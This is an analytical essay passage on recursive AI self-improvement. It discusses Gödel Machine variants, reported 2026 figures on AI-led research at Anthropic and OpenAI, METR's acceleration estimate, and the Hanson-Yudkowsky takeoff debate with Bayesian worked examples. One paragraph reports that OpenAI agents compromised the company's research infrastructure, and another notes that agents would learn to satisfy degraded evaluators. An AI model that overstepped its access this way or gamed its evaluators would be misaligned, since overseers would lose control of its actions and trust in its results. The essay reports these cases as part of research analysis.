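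By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine was partly recursive. The agent that edited the code improved, judging by the difference between 39% and 50%, but the rules for choosing parents and accepting offspring stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly shown open-ended improvement in its ability to improve.

Later systems try to change parts that were fixed in earlier ones. The Huxley Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by the success of all their descendants, because an agent's own score proved a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. It produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but keeps the standard of success stable for a period so that the agents have a consistent target. Changing the evaluators might prevent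 the agents from exhausting a fixed test, but if the evaluators get worse, the agents will learn to satisfy bad ones. People still designed the outer process in both systems, so neither removes the limit that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### How much of the research AI does

At the leading companies, people and AI agents improve AI together, and progress there is a better test of self-improvement than a small experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how far it had automated its research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

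*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The index could easily be off because a Claude model rates Claude's contribution, and it measures the share of tasks rather than the share of progress. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in about six months is large enough that moderate errors would not erase it.

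OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

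OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise in line with these numbers. As agents take over the easy tasks, researchers spend more time on tasks that are hard to automate, as Amdahl's law would predict. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The company's computing power had also grown considerably, which alone would allow more experiments.

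Safety problems added delays that models of self-improvement usually leave out. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it restricted its strongest class of models again in August, the computing power used for experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, and that work made up for about 85% of the drop. Most of the computing power therefore stayed in use, although the work on weaker models may have been worth less.

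METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, conducting interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined index of test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

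METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate depends heavily on the 80% guess, because METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic had announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing for takeoff, but the episode shows how much a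 company's wording can affect the way readers understand its results.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) allows that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they show progress continuing at the faster pace. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though the analysis behind this conclusion is redacted.

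A doubled pace fits a year's progress into six months, which is still far from a hard takeoff. It would matter more if each gain in AI raised the pace again, but comparing two periods cannot establish whether that happens. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Anthropic's automation index comes close to 100% by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that a trend measured over about half a year will continue into the tasks that have so far been hardest to automate.

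In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he previously believed, because more capable models have added research labour faster than he expected. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more computers. A speed-up of about two from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels nearly all the benefit, but the shortage could become a serious limit later.

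Davidson also says that many better algorithms may work only at larger scales, as the transformer's growing advantage would suggest. If so, adding researchers would be a poor substitute for larger training runs.

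## How much weight the evolutionary comparison can bear

Nobody has measured what happens after AI takes over its own improvement, so both sides still argue from older histories, above all evolution, and each distrusts how the other does it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over method in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. They knew much the same facts about apes, farming and computer chips, and Hanson thought the gap came from the abstractions each relied on.

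### Tested categories and causal models

An abstraction, in Hanson's sense, leaves out some details of a thing to bring out others. His example in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* is a hammer. Its length and the mass of its head matter for how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter if it is hung on a wall as decoration. A hammer and a mask may therefore be alike as decorations but quite unlike as tools for hitting. For self-improving AI, Hanson chose the categories of economists who study growth and innovation, because many researchers had spent decades testing them against data. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he imagines a physicist who proposes that a new kind of matter fills the empty regions of distant space, and says we should want to find or make some nearby before believing in it. His later post *Vet Abstractions* repeats that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is their use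 of unvetted abstractions.

Hanson counts perhaps four occasions when growth abruptly sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Extrapolating from these, he expected another transition, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent version, in which the transition itself lasts about a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster. So the critic with the most developed historical method expects growth to speed up sharply, and mainly doubts that one AI would leave everyone else behind.

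Hanson also offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build better ones still. By 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", since Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not redesign its members' minds.

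Yudkowsky divides forecasting problems into three kinds in *The Weak Inside View*. An engineer who understands every part of a rocket can calculate its path before launch. Someone planning a project much like earlier ones should look up how long those took and ignore reasons why this one will be different. This is called taking the outside view. When the causes themselves have changed, Yudkowsky thinks both approaches fail, and the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw rough conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

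In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objects that Hanson's list of transitions comes close to assuming its conclusion, because putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one name implies that the last will behave like the others. He asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers would not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This important concession shows that tested categories can fail, but it gives no reason to trust untested ones.

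### Why old trends break

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates his worry using an idea from economics. The Phillips curve is a pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. A central bank that tries to use this pattern to create jobs by accepting more inflation will succeed only until workers expect the higher inflation. Suppose workers accept 2% pay rises because they expect prices to rise by 2%, and prices then rise by 5%. Labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire. If inflation stays at 5%, workers start to ask for 5% pay rises, and the extra jobs disappear while the inflation remains.

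Economists had observed the curve while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and employees changed their expectations and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the Lucas critique, that a pattern can hold for years and still fail once someone changes the conditions behind it. Forecasters therefore need to model the behaviour that produces the pattern.

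This generalizes Yudkowsky's point that chips would not keep improving at their old rate once computers did the research. If the engineers were programs that thought a million times faster than humans, they could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why the next generation of chips should still take eighteen months.

The slow growth of animal brains is a curve of the same sort. Mutation and selection produced it, and an AI that redesigned itself would use neither in the same form, so critics can't simply extend the old curve. But nobody can infer from the Lucas critique which way a curve will shift. Yudkowsky needs a causal model to get from "the old trend may break" to "growth will be much faster", and his model is much better for chips than for minds. Engineers who think faster should finish sooner, other things being equal, whereas nobody knows how hard each improvement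 to a mind would be. The critique also applies to the rise of humans, the history that defenders prefer. Selection and culture produced that rise, so a defender who rejects the slow record because the mechanism has changed has to explain why the human leap still counts as evidence.

Several causal models can fit the same history, as Yudkowsky points out in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. For example, past growth in chip speeds could have depended on the passage of time, on exponentially growing investment, or on how fast researchers think. These explanations predict very different rates of progress once computers do the research.

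Hanson's preferred tools have the same problem. He had written a growth model with machine workers, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it left out workers who think faster than people. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a tested model before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson replied that the simplest models treat labour as one total quantity, but he agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. He gave no rule for deciding how many such changes are too many.

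The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares what each man's method led him to expect. It favours Hanson on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and benefit from one another's improvements, and on how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had inferred from human evolution that better algorithms would matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a human-level mind. Nearly all the progress that followed used vastly more computing power than that. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and in expecting AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains.

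Some readers disagreed with this scoring. One gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting AI soon and with a very general design, and Hanson a clear win on computing power and large investments. There are only a few predictions to score, and none is about takeoff itself. The mistake about computing power is still relevant, because Yudkowsky made it by applying a lesson from the evolution of human brains to AI.

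### Likenesses and differences

A forecaster who relies on past cases also has to decide which cases count. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who takes the outside view gets a different answer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious comparison was the steady improvement of chips, while Hanson thought it was earlier jumps in economic growth. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson also compares forecasts of an AI explosion to start-ups' promises to investors of sudden enormous sales, and adds that few species or nations ever grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google did find enormous demand, so no universal law forbids it.

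A participant in the discussion of *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* proposed removing the labels, listing the events as plain facts, and asking how much those facts imply. For the evolutionary comparison, that means considering each similarity and difference separately and asking how it would affect the speed of a takeoff.

| Comparison | Possible lesson for AI | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
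| **Likenesses** | | |
| A search without foresight produced human intelligence | Engineers should be able to produce it too | Defenders, though it implies little about speed |
| Humans overtook other apes after modest changes to the brain | Ability may rise sharply past a threshold | Defenders |
| Culture released learning that had been going to waste | AI may have an overhang of its own | Defenders |
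| Abilities tend to rise by steps as neuron counts grow, from insects to primates | More computing power may bring steady gains | Critics |
| **Differences** | | |
| An AI can copy itself, run faster, grow and edit its own code | Growth could outpace anything in evolution | Defenders |
| Developers can design training environments | AI can practise whatever it most needs to learn | Defenders |
| Selection on apes changed direction, while developers always want useful AI | AI may improve without a late jump | Critics |
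| Animals gather experience simply by living, while useful training data can run short | Lack of data may slow AI down | Critics |
| Language came late in evolution and early in AI | AI may already have had the gain that language brings | Critics |
| Brains use very little energy | Power may limit AI | Critics, weakly, since developers can buy more |

The table shows that neither side can simply call evolution a good or bad analogy for AI development. Defenders of hard takeoff need the two to be alike when they cite humans, but different when they explain why crows never took off. Critics who cite the slow growth of brains rely on the similarity that defenders deny, and those who agree with Christiano about selection also rely on a difference. Counting the rows would not settle whether the analogy holds, because some matter far more than others and several overlap.

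The differences in copying and self-editing matter most for takeoff, because they concern the process that is supposed to make it fast. Animals also provide the least evidence about these differences. *Model Combination and Adjustment* suggests using similar past projects to predict how long a textbook will take, and detailed technical knowledge to predict which spacecraft will land. It warns that neither approach may predict very well where the causes are new and poorly understood. Hard takeoff seems to be such a case, which is a reason to ask how much the evolutionary record should change anyone's opinion before asking in which direction.

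### How far the record should move belief

A fact is evidence for one hypothesis over another only as far as it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sudden gains in intelligence are easy for a capable designer to find and that they are rare for everyone. The record to explain is that many animal lineages became fairly intelligent and then none of them ran away (leave humans aside for the moment). If sudden gains are rare, this record is what we should expect, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. Call its probability if sudden gains are easy q. Starting from even odds, the belief that they are easy should become

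q / (q + 0.95)

| Probability of the record if sudden gains are easy (q) | Belief that they are easy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 50% |

Both sides can accept the 0.95 but disagree about q. A critic who thinks evolution would very probably have found any easy gain might set q at 0.2, which makes the record strong evidence against easy gains. A defender who thinks evolution would probably have missed them might set q at 0.8, which makes the same record only weak evidence. Repeating that evolution ran an enormous number of trials, or that its record is very long, doesn't help unless it changes q.

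The value of q depends on whether evolution could have reached the easy gains. Some might have been within its reach, such as a better arrangement of neurons that helps at every step. Others might be open only to a designer, such as changes that are useless until several are in place, or the ability to rewrite one's own code. Suppose the record has a probability of 0.05 if the easy gains are of the first kind and 0.95 if they are of the second. Someone who thinks the second kind is three times as likely as the first gets a q of 0.725 and ends at 43%. If they think the first kind is three times as likely, q is 0.275 and they end at 22%. The record almost rules out easy gains that evolution could have reached, but it is little evidence against the kind open only to a designer, on which hard takeoff mostly depends.

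The number of lineages is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each of four clever lineages had a 70% chance of missing sudden gains in intelligence even if such gains were easy. If they missed them for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four did so is 24%, which is strong evidence for the critics. If all four missed them for the same reason, such as slightly cleverer animals leaving no more offspring, the chance stays at 70%, and the other three failures add no evidence beyond the first.

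Including humans in the comparison makes it harder to choose the evidence. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), is Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that such an explosion is impossible. Chollet pointed out that the most brilliant people don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this is what we would see in a world where a mind a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do so, which puts the test above into words. He also asked why such arguments wouldn't equally prove that humans could never far outperform chimpanzees. That is a good question for critics, but defenders should also have to explain why their own arguments wouldn't have predicted a takeoff among crows.

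A defender of hard takeoff has one good reason to give the human case more weight. Finding a key quickly in a dark room is strong evidence that it was easy to find, but failing to find it is little evidence either way. If evolution was a poor searcher, its one success could be more informative than its many failures. However, we were bound to find ourselves in the lineage that succeeded, whether or not success was easy.

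As a simplified example, suppose ten lineages might have made a leap like ours and exactly one did. Each lineage's chance is 1 in 100 if such leaps are rare and 1 in 10 if they are fairly easy. The probability of exactly one success is then 9% if leaps are rare and 39% if they are fairly easy, so belief in fairly easy leaps rises from 50% to 81%. But nobody would be here to count the successes unless at least one lineage had succeeded. The Self-Sampling Assumption corrects for this by taking at least one success as given. The probability of exactly one is then 96% if leaps are rare and 59% if they are fairly easy, so belief in fairly easy leaps falls from 50% to 38%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the figure remains 81%. If "easy" means an even chance for each lineage, the nine failures lower belief in easy leaps to 10% under the Self-Indication Assumption and 1% under the Self-Sampling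 Assumption.

These figures concern leaps that animals can make, so a defender of hard takeoff who expects AI to succeed by means unavailable to animals can accept even the 1%. But that defender must then either stop using the human leap as evidence or explain what it has in common with an AI rewriting its own code. Similarly, critics who exclude humans because culture produced most of the human leap should allow that crows and octopuses may have stopped because they lacked culture. In that case, their failure to take off is poor evidence about the limits of intelligence.
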